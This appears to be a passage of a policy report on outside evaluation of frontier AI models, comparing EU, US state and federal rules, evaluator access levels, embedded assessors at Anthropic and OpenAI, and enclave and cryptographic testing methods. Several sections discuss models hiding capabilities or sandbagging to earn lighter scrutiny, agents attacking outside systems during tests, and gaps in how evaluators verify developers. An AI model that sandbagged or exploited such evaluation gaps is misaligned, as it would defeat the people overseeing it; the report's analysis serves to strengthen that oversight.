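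The arrangement has worked because developers value AISI's skills and trust it with unfiltered models. The US block on early access for AISI, which lasted until October, showed the arrangement's weakness. A British statute might not have prevented the block, since the models and the companies are in the United States. But a right to test models before they are sold in Britain would at least give developers a commercial reason to argue against such a block.

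### A model that crosses a threshold without growing

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has a model on the market that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The company trains it further on scientific reasoning, which adds no parameters and increases the total computing power used in training by 1 percent. The new version crosses the company's own threshold for helping with novel biological weapons.

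The model was already above every computing threshold, and the company was already above the revenue threshold, so neither stand-in registers a change. The measures respond as follows:

- **EU Code:** The new version scores higher on weapons tests, so the "similarly safe" exception no longer covers that risk. The developer must update its report and have outsiders test for weapons before it releases the new version. If hacking ability and its other risks haven't changed, the exception may still cover them.
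- **California and New York:** The developer publishes a transparency report if this counts as a new or substantially modified model. It doesn't have to invite an evaluator.
- **Illinois:** Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar report. From 2028 the annual auditor could also check whether the company added the safeguards in its framework, perhaps many months after the release.
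- **Executive Order 14409:** Nothing happens, because the classified benchmark covers hacking and not biology. If the model had instead become much better at hacking, the NSA could designate it, and the developer could then choose whether to grant access.

Only the Code requires an outside evaluation because a model has become more dangerous, and that evaluation doesn't necessarily get more thorough as the risk grows. The Code has a general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, but no rule that a model at a higher risk level needs white-box access or a longer test.

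The gap is larger if the company uses the new version only internally, because the Code doesn't require outside evaluation until a model is about to go on the market. During development, the company can rely on lighter tests of its own. A developer that holds a model back because it is dangerous can therefore postpone the outside evaluation too, so the rule's timing can mean less scrutiny for more dangerous models. The Commission could still try to use its own powers, though the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Illinois requires frameworks to cover risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so its auditors may see part of what the EU's evaluators would miss.

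### Why not make danger the only trigger?

Computing power has a big advantage over measured danger because a developer knows it before training ends and can't easily dispute it. The developer's own staff are usually the first to measure a model's danger, so if a law applied only to models that had shown a dangerous ability, a company could avoid it by testing badly.

A proxy for a model's ability works well for deciding who has to test, but the ability itself is a better basis for deciding how closely outsiders should examine the model. The EU takes roughly this approach. Its rules would be stronger if an outsider sometimes repeated the quick benchmarks that let a developer skip external evaluation.

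### Are there enough evaluators?

METR's assessment of Anthropic covered one question and took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If 15 developers each released two models a year and outsiders spent that long on each of the Code's four main risks, the work would take 3,300 person-weeks a year, or about 73 people working 45 weeks each. With 300 models a year, it would take more than 700 people.

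The lower number looks achievable, though not easy. The chairs of the drafting group wanted 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit alone, and warned that ordinary government pay and hiring wouldn't attract the best people. The higher number doesn't look achievable soon. The shortage of qualified people is a good reason to concentrate on the most capable models, but it doesn't justify exempting them. The "similarly safe" exception already helps by removing repeat work on models no more dangerous than earlier ones.

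Illinois may need a different kind of auditor, such as an accountant or security auditor, who can check whether a company followed its procedures. The state then wouldn't have to compete for every expert who can judge a biological weapons test, but these auditors would be less able to tell whether the procedures were any good.

### Secrecy and empty compliance

Developers can reasonably worry about the Commission's powers. An official or outside expert with the weights is another target for thieves, and switching off the logs removes one way to catch a dishonest evaluator. The rules reduce these risks by requiring experts to have security protocols, and the Commission could reduce them further by working on the developer's premises and keeping its own logs where the developer can't read them.

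Outsiders can't check the NSA's classified benchmark, and neither the order nor the EU's rules on evaluations guarantee that the public will learn any results. A secret test can still stop a bad release if officials act on it, but it does much less for public trust. A short statement of which model officials tested and whether it crossed the threshold would help attackers very little.

The most serious objection to audits like Illinois' is that a developer can comply without making its models safer, because the auditor checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote. A company that promised to test "as appropriate" would pass more easily than one that promised six weeks of outside testing, so audits could encourage vaguer promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they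 work, but an auditor can show that a process works only if it is specific enough to test.

But even a narrow audit can find failures that model evaluations miss, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters on contractors' sessions. Compliance audits and model evaluations therefore can't replace each other, but Illinois requires only the audits.

In the table, a dash marks a missing entry.

| Measure | Trigger | Examiner | Access owed | What becomes public | Maximum penalty | In force |
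|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, developer's duty to evaluate | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer | None for outsiders | – | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Same class, unless the model is "similarly safe" or no evaluator is available | Independent evaluators whom the developer chooses | "Adequate", with internals where appropriate; 20 or more business days suits most tests | A summary, where needed | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply to the underlying duties | Published July 2025 |
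| EU Commission's evaluations | Too little information on compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | AI Office or experts it appoints | What the evaluation needs, up to weights and employee-level access | No duty to publish results | Same as the Act, including for refusing access | August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Computing power, plus revenue for heavier duties | None | None | Framework and transparency reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
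| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | None | None | Framework and transparency reports | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Independent auditor whom the developer hires | Enough to audit compliance | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Classified measure of hacking ability | Federal government | Voluntary, up to 30 days | No duty to publish results | None | June and August 2026 |
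| White House Accord | A company's signature | External auditor | – | – | None | Signed September 2026 |
| UK | No statute | AISI, by agreement | None by law | AISI's choice, within its agreements | None | – |

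## Could access deepen as models become more dangerous?

Under the EU Code, outsiders must test a model that is more dangerous than its predecessor, but their access can stay as shallow as before. Some researchers want evaluators to get deeper access as the danger grows. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting evaluators work inside their companies, though they did so amid public alarm over the Hugging Face breach, not because a threshold required it.

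### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. Each combines access to the model, information about it, and time, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | When it might suit | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Queries before release, early checkpoints, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, filters on or off | Sensitive topics in the training data, the system prompt, statements about internal test results, how well the filters work | At least 20 business days |
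| AL2 | A significant jump in capability | Fine-tuning on data the evaluator picks, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed test methods, settings and tools of the deployed product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | A step change in capability where the decision to deploy depends on the results | Activations and gradients, training towards any goal, full access to the filters | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

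They also suggest AL3 when privacy-preserving tools make white-box access safe enough. In their view, the levels match the three standards the Code uses to define "appropriate" access, which are best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They treat AL1 as the minimum for developers that sign the Code.

OpenAI's ordinary outside testing, as the company describes it, comes close to AL1 in model access. OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations see the models' written reasoning. Across the industry, the bigger shortfall has been in testing time. Testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, which was far below the minimum.

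Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach", because developers have already offered most parts of it to somebody and its remaining security risks look manageable. AL3 would be new, as in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

They acknowledge that researchers still have to work out when evaluators need deeper access, and they don't put a number on a "significant jump" or a "step change". GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. A developer could call that a jump while its critics called it a step change.

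A harder problem is that the access level depends on the model's ability, which is what evaluators are trying to measure. As with the Code's "similarly safe" exception, a model that hid its ability could get the lightest check, here AL1. A developer could reduce this risk by starting at AL2 whenever a model used much more computing power than its predecessor, and by granting AL3 for occasional, randomly chosen models.

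A company could also choose the access level according to the claim it is making, and provide AL3 when it releases a model because its own tests put the model below a threshold. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 would then qualify for AL3, even if nobody could agree on how big an advance the model was.

### How much confidence does access buy?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for the confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

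- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a look at the company as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

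Deep access to a model doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. In its 2025 review, METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power it had used for its models, and reading the models' activations would not have made that possible. An evaluator with AL3 access could still depend on the company's word about who uses a model internally and whether the monitoring is on.

Brundage and colleagues want access to be proportional to an audit's scope and the assurance it is meant to give. They recommend AAL-2 according to how advanced a developer is, which is a rough stand-in for danger, and they admit that choosing the right level is complex. Their proposals for keeping audits current are more useful for a model that crosses a threshold. New releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews, and old findings would lapse automatically when a key assumption stopped being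 true, such as the assumption that the model can't carry out a network attack.

Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work from its proposals. According to the paper, being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets a minimum for independent evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever they are evaluating. The access required could increase with the difficulty of the claim being tested, since checking for sandbagging takes more access than checking for one dangerous answer.

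The forum recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model when its users can. This works less well for dangerous models, because a developer that restricts a model is unlikely to let many users fine-tune it. The recommendation may then not apply, even though someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model freely.

AEF-1 also has gaps on ownership. Bak-Coleman points out that it requires an evaluator to disclose a stake held by the developer's competitor but doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. An evaluator controlled by a competitor could therefore meet the standard and still be a poor choice for AL3, where it would see the developer's most valuable secrets.

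### A model that crosses a cyber threshold

Suppose a developer sells model A with light cyber filters. A completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Its successor, B, succeeds in nine of ten. With the owners' permission, B also breaks into well-protected real systems using previously unknown flaws. The developer declares that B has crossed the company's cyber threshold and uses the AL scale to set evaluators' access.

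| Group | Access to A | Access to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cyber evaluator and government institute | AL1 | AL3, on the developer's premises or servers | Gain depth, information and time |
| Biology evaluator | AL1 | AL1, if B's biology scores have barely moved | No change |
| Evaluator that can't show it can contain B | AL1, on its own machines | Tests that the developer hosts | Loses control over its test environment |
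| Vetted defenders | Public product | Version with relaxed filters for defensive work | Gain use of the model, but not its internals |
| Unaffiliated researchers | Public product with light filters | Public product with strict filters, or nothing | Lose access |

The first two rows follow from Charnock and colleagues' AL scale. That scale covers only evaluators, so the other rows follow from the security rules that developers have adopted. The security around models has to advance with their abilities, as OpenAI wrote after outside tests went wrong in the summer.

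The verified break-ins are enough to show that B crossed the threshold. The evaluators need AL3 for the next decision, whether B's safeguards are good enough for release. AL3 gives them the filters, the thresholds at which the filters block a request, and the prompts the developer used to train the filters. They could then search for weaknesses methodically and test whether someone who stole B could restore any hacking ability the developer had tried to remove.

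Total scrutiny could still fall. If 300 researchers had been studying A through the public product, then to increase scrutiny, two teams with AL3 access to B would have to find more than those researchers would have found. The developer could avoid losing scrutiny of the filters by putting them on a weaker model and letting the public attack them, as Anthropic did in its contests.

### METR inside Anthropic

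Embedded evaluation goes beyond the AL scale because the evaluators examine the company as well as its models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose authors include Charnock, argues that much of the risk now depends on how developers use models internally, which outside queries can't show. It recommends starting with how companies monitor their AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also argues that embedding evaluators allows stronger security controls, which would address part of the case against deep access.

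The six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, UA.News reports. Unlike the METR reviewers of 2025, the embedded team should be able to find things nobody thought to send it.

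Accounts differ on what the team can't see. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. CNA says Anthropic may redact information in these areas from METR's reports, and includes only certain details of architecture. The difference matters for a model that does some of its reasoning outside language, because an evaluator who didn't know the model worked this way might trust its written reasoning too much.

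Reuters also mentions no rule separating the six from METR's other work. That became more important in November, when METR agreed to assess OpenAI as well. METR restricts its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, which would help if the two teams share no members.

METR is the only partner in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, and Anthropic describes its other partnerships as early and more limited. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of one report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. It was in talks with Hugging Face in October.

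Anthropic's tiers depend on the evaluator, so a more dangerous model doesn't automatically move anyone up. On the AL scale, SecureBio would have a strong claim to the deepest access, because it is checking the section on chemical and biological weapons. The difference is somewhat justified, because METR is studying risks that arise inside the company and needs to see internal systems to do that. SecureBio may need only the test data, the unfiltered model and the experts' comments, but it needs all three.

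### What became of OpenAI's pledge?

Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that give its four assessors much less access than an employee would have. The table compares these assessors with METR's team at Anthropic, and a dash marks a missing entry.

| Evaluator | Access to the model | Information | Time |
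|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | – | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk teams see them | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Queries to selected models and training checkpoints | Relevant code and data, rewards and reasoning from training, monitoring records | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Queries to checkpoints from one training run | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run | – |
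| Transluce at OpenAI | Queries to a handful of models, with their raw reasoning | Selected alignment tests, many past transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | – | – |

On the AL scale, these agreements are strongest on length of access. Six weeks is about 30 business days and four months is about 85, both above the minimum for AL1 and AL2. Apollo will also see relevant training data, and as of January, Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that disclosed more about such data than AL1 requires. But as OpenAI describes it, the model access for Apollo, METR and Transluce consists mainly of queries, as in AL1.

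Goodfire is the exception, since it will analyse model internals. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the assessor with the deepest access to OpenAI's models is also the one whose work is least aimed at the public. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

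Assessors' access to staff is another weak point. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so such an employee couldn't report a manager's mistake to Apollo without the company knowing first.

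Some employees may already be afraid to talk. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. The firings could discourage others from talking even if they were justified. All three researchers think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why that was necessary when Altman had already promised it.

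OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The programme may well satisfy the accord, but it doesn't satisfy the pledge, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable to" an employee's.

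Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the same accord, but a signature alone doesn't show that a company has let any evaluator in.

Two features of OpenAI's programme are worth copying. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, so at least one assessor will start where new abilities are likely to appear. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. If every evaluator did this, outsiders could see whether companies refuse more requests as their models become more dangerous.

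### Can six people cover a company?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and warns that auditors in large organisations find real problems only in areas they have time to examine.

METR's earlier study of AI research at Anthropic gives a rough idea of what six people can do. The study took 27.5 person-weeks for one broad question. Six people have about 78 person-weeks in three months, enough for nearly three such questions. GovAI's three starting areas would use all of that time and leave none for a new model or a serious incident. Apollo's six people have about 100 person-weeks for four claims about whether models try to undermine their developers' control, or roughly 25 per claim.

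Krell is therefore right that a team this size can't check everything, but it can learn something about the whole company from a random sample. If METR picked 60 internal incident reports at random and found that Anthropic had handled all of them properly, it could reject, with 95 percent confidence, the possibility that Anthropic mishandled 5 percent or more of all such reports. The evaluator has to pick the reports, because 60 chosen by the company would prove very little. OpenAI's control over scope and contacts may thus be a bigger problem than the number of assessors.

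Random checks are unlikely to find a single disaster. If one report in 1,000 conceals a catastrophe, an evaluator who reads 60 at random has only a 6 percent chance of finding it. Evaluators need tips from staff to find such a case, which is another reason to let employees approach them privately.

Krell also thinks Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision works against the company. Large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate and use procedures tested over decades. Examiners have seen banks fail and know many of the warning signs, but METR has no comparable record of AI companies causing catastrophes. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable. Other security specialists who spoke to the magazine were more positive, and one called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

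### Familiarity and the next invitation

Rotating examiners matters because those who stay too long may begin to think like the people they examine. Anthropic's staff will tell METR more if they treat its team as colleagues, but people find it harder to write that a colleague's work was careless.

METR's record so far is mildly reassuring. By May 2026, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's arguments for months, and it still concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. But those reviewers didn't share an office with the people they criticised. Anthropic's later job talks with a member of METR's team are less reassuring, and AEF-1's employment check would miss both such talks and past consulting.

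Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include such periods. Rotating assessors would also help, though each newcomer needs time to learn the company's systems and each person who leaves takes secrets with them. An easier check would be to have a second team, which never enters the company, review the same document from its text alone. Where the two teams disagreed, readers could ask whether the embedded team had learned something inside the company or had stopped questioning the company.

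A bank also can't dismiss its examiners, whereas a developer can decline to renew an evaluator's agreement. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address developers using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. Transluce may soon be in this position, writing its first report while OpenAI decides what access to give it next. The two plan to follow the six-week pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce isn't taking payment and can appeal disagreements to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI could still decide not to invite it back.

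Companies could make it harder to hide the withdrawal of outside access. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, so readers would notice a missing report within a few months. If findings also expired when access ended, as Brundage and colleagues' proposal would allow, a developer that removed its evaluators could no longer rely on their earlier approval.

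A developer could also commit in its safety framework to internally use models past a threshold only if evaluators have embedded access. It would then have to stop using such a model if it sent the evaluators away. The developer could still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did eight times in less than three years, but it would have to do so in public.

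## Can outsiders inspect a model without being able to take or misuse it?

METR's six embedded staff get deep access because Anthropic trusts them. If technical controls limited what evaluators could take or misuse, a developer would depend less on their honesty and so could admit more of them. Several such controls exist, but nearly all the evidence about them comes from small pilots.

### Using the internals without having the weights

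A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Its activations last only while it processes an input. An evaluator may learn a lot about 500 answers from a recording of the activations behind them, but nobody can use the recording to ask the model a new question. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* therefore treats viewing the weights, viewing the activations and changing either of them as separate permissions.

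Inspecting a model also produces far less data than copying it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, so a copy takes up 2 terabytes. If an evaluator asks 500 questions, gets answers of 300 tokens each, and records 16,384 numbers per token at one layer, the recording takes up about 4.9 gigabytes. If the evaluator needs only one probe score per answer, the scores take up about 2 kilobytes.

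Raw activations can still reveal a model's weights. Some steps inside a model only multiply the incoming numbers by a table of weights, and anyone who sees enough of the numbers going in and coming out can solve for the table. If a step takes in 16,384 numbers, the tokens in about 55 answers could be enough to solve for its table. A developer that returns scores instead of raw activations avoids most of this risk.

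The four main arrangements differ in where the test runs and who can see it. A secure enclave is hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator submits | Where the test runs | What comes back | Who has to trust whom | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box interface | Questions and code for approval | Developer's servers | Approved results, such as probe scores | Evaluator trusts the developer to run the right model and not misuse the questions; developer trusts its own code review | Developer sees the test; approved code may leak secrets |
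| On-site work | Questions and tools | Company machines | Notes and results that the company has cleared | Evaluator trusts the machines; developer trusts the people | Evaluators can remember secrets; developer can watch the test |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted questions and code that both sides approve | Protected hardware, often in a cloud | Agreed results, for one side or both | Both trust the chip maker, the software and the checks on it | Flaws in the hardware or software |
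| Cryptographic proof | A stated test | Developer's servers | A result and a proof of how the developer got it | Evaluator trusts the mathematics, but needs a link to the deployed model | Developer sees the test; the test itself may be poor |

### An interface for approved operations

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model deliberately gets hazardous biology questions wrong. With a white-box interface, the test could work like this:

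1. The developer tells the evaluator which layers the interface can read and which model version it will run.
2. The evaluator writes the code for the probe and tries it on an open model.
3. The evaluator submits the code, the 500 questions, and some harmless examples of honest and deliberately wrong answers. The developer checks that the code returns only scores.
4. The developer's servers train the probe on the harmless examples, then run it while the model answers the hazardous questions.
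5. The evaluator gets 500 scores and a record of which answers were correct. The weights, activations and hazardous answers stay on the servers.

A limit on output protects the weights even when the code review fails. If the developer's reviewers missed code that hid pieces of the weights in the scores, each run would leak at most 2 kilobytes, and stealing the whole model would take a billion runs. If each run could return 4.9 gigabytes, about 400 runs would be enough.

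The evaluator has less protection, because the developer has seen all the questions and the evaluator has only the developer's word that the right model answered them. Follow-up work is also slow. If the probe gives a surprising score and the evaluator wants to read another layer, they may have to submit new code and wait for another review. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had a correct signal from their probes but couldn't confirm it, so quick follow-up tests could matter a great deal.

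### Working on company machines

On-site evaluators can follow up faster because they sit at the machine. They bring their own questions and tools, work under supervision, and take away only what the company has cleared. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries routinely use, such as document review rooms, escorts and event reports. They also mention barring outsiders' own devices from wireless networks.

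Hurel and colleagues rate permission to read a model's internals as high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Their suggested controls include environments that don't allow exports. That would work well for the weights, because 2 terabytes is too much to memorise, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator from remembering a training method that might be worth a lot to a competitor.

Access to the servers themselves carries other risks. Hurel and colleagues rate stolen logins and lingering access as high risks there, and say such access is the hardest to detect and revoke. A developer can reduce both risks by giving evaluators a separate machine that connects only to the model under test.

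### Keeping the questions private too

A developer can see the evaluator's test in both of these arrangements. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that this makes the results harder to trust. They define a mutual privacy problem using what each side wants to keep private (P) and what it needs from the other (R). With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, the problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

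P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

In the biology example, the first overlap contains the activations, which the evaluator needs and the developer wants to protect. The second contains details of the test. The developer may want to watch the test to check that the evaluator follows the agreed rules, but would then see the questions.

Even an honest developer could accidentally train on test questions kept in its logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Some developers promise not to keep logs, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set to avoid exposing their fully private questions. Questions about weapons or hacking may also contain information that a government doesn't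 want to share with a company.

A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell the developer and the outside inspectors only what each needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would lose some control.

Keeping test methods secret from developers can also make audits less effective. After METR audited an early Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more information about the model instead. That should help evaluators elicit the model's capabilities, but developers still couldn't point out mistakes in tests they haven't seen.

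### The same test in an enclave

An enclave could solve much of the mutual privacy problem. Its chip contains a secret key from the manufacturer, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side can compare this fingerprint with the one it expects before sending anything. The biology test would then work like this:

1. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers over it.
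2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the encrypted questions and the probe.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret parts if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the model, reads the activations and calculates the scores.
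6. The enclave sends the scores to whoever the two sides agreed should get them, then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

The developer never sees the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator never sees the model's weights or activations. In theory, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break this privacy, but a software flaw or a leak of the chip's secrets could also break it.

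### What the pilots showed

OpenMined, a nonprofit, has spent years building PySyft, software for this kind of work. It was a partner of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has also announced a collaboration on evaluations using PySyft.

In 2024 OpenMined tested an enclave with staff from AISI and Anthropic. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the test used two public stand-ins, the old model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

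Human work therefore took up almost all the time. If an evaluator needed separate approval for each of 40 versions of a probe, and each approval took as long as in the pilot, the discussions alone would take about 18 hours. The two sides could save most of that time by approving a range of settings at once. The researchers could also see the model's full architecture, which was harmless for GPT-2 but would be a problem for a secret model.

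Google went further in 2026 by using a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an audit organisation, tested it on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, covering subjects such as CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. Google announced the work on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

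AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends. The partners couldn't inspect or check all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary and removing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't independently rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. This made Google part of the checking process as well as the model's owner and the cloud provider. An independent verifier would make the arrangement more convincing.

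Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of an enclave system that Meta built to process private messages with AI. The auditors found 28 issues, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections. The system used the same kind of AMD and Nvidia technology as the 2024 pilot. The audit is a good reason to inspect an enclave before putting a valuable model in it, but not to reject enclaves altogether, because other ways of giving access have flaws too.

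### The missing test on a frontier-sized model

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, that chip could hold at most 40 billion weights. A trillion-weight model would need 25 such chips for the weights alone, and the chips would have to exchange data constantly. According to the report on the 2024 pilot, the timing of those exchanges could reveal secrets about the model, a problem researchers still have to solve.

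Both pilots' reports cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5 percent for the computing overhead, but neither pilot measured it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought these tools still needed to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. For example, enclaves required all parties to be online at the same time.

Neither pilot's report describes anyone reading activations. There is no known documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an outside evaluator reading the activations of a frontier-sized closed model through an enclave or a white-box interface. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators get direct access to weights for such work, but they name no examples and seem to count developers' own employees as evaluators. Goodfire's planned study of OpenAI's models could be such a case, depending on how OpenAI arranges it.

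### Proving that a test took place

A developer could run the test itself and use cryptography to prove the result, so that nobody has to trust its report. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. It can't later find different weights that match the code. It then runs the agreed test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result came from those weights without revealing them. The evaluator can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

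This would help show whether evaluators tested the same model that the public uses, which the other methods do less well. Developers often give evaluators an early version, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and outsiders can't easily tell how it differs from the released one. If the developer also proved that its public product ran on the committed weights, customers would know that evaluators had tested the same model. Bucknall and colleagues think such guarantees may be possible in the longer term. For now they suggest giving each version a unique label, which would help honest developers avoid mix-ups but wouldn't stop a dishonest developer from switching labels.

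However, a proof can show that a model scored 20 percent on 500 questions, but not whether the questions were good or the model deliberately underperformed. Two proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also let the developer see the whole audit, so they protect the weights but not the questions. There is no known record of anyone using such a proof on a frontier-sized closed model.

### Why answers are harder to protect than weights

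A full copy of the model in the example is 2 terabytes, but dangerous instructions might fit in 10 kilobytes. An output limit that makes stealing the weights impractical could still let through complete instructions for a weapon. These methods therefore protect much better against theft than against misuse.

The same goes for lasting harm to the model. If an evaluator fine-tunes a copy on the developer's servers or in an enclave, the developer can make sure the altered copy never leaves and is deleted afterwards. A stolen login would also be less useful, because it would allow only approved operations.

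Private testing can make misuse harder to catch. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff could read the model's answers but Google couldn't. If a helpful-only version of a much more capable model were tested this way, a dishonest evaluator could ask for a real attack plan and the developer wouldn't see the answer. Grading the answers inside the enclave and releasing only the scores would prevent this, but automated graders make mistakes. Experts could instead check the answers in a supervised room, though developers would still need to vet the experts.

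Enclaves also do little to stop agents from attacking outside systems. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its test environment, the enclave's fingerprint would change and the test would stop. But an enclave with an open internet connection wouldn't have stopped the agents in AISI's July incident, so evaluators would still need network limits and live monitoring.

Hazardous findings also need the same protection no matter how the evaluator obtained them. Developers can therefore use these methods to give vetted evaluators deeper access with less fear of theft, but the methods don't make it safe to give everyone an unfiltered model.
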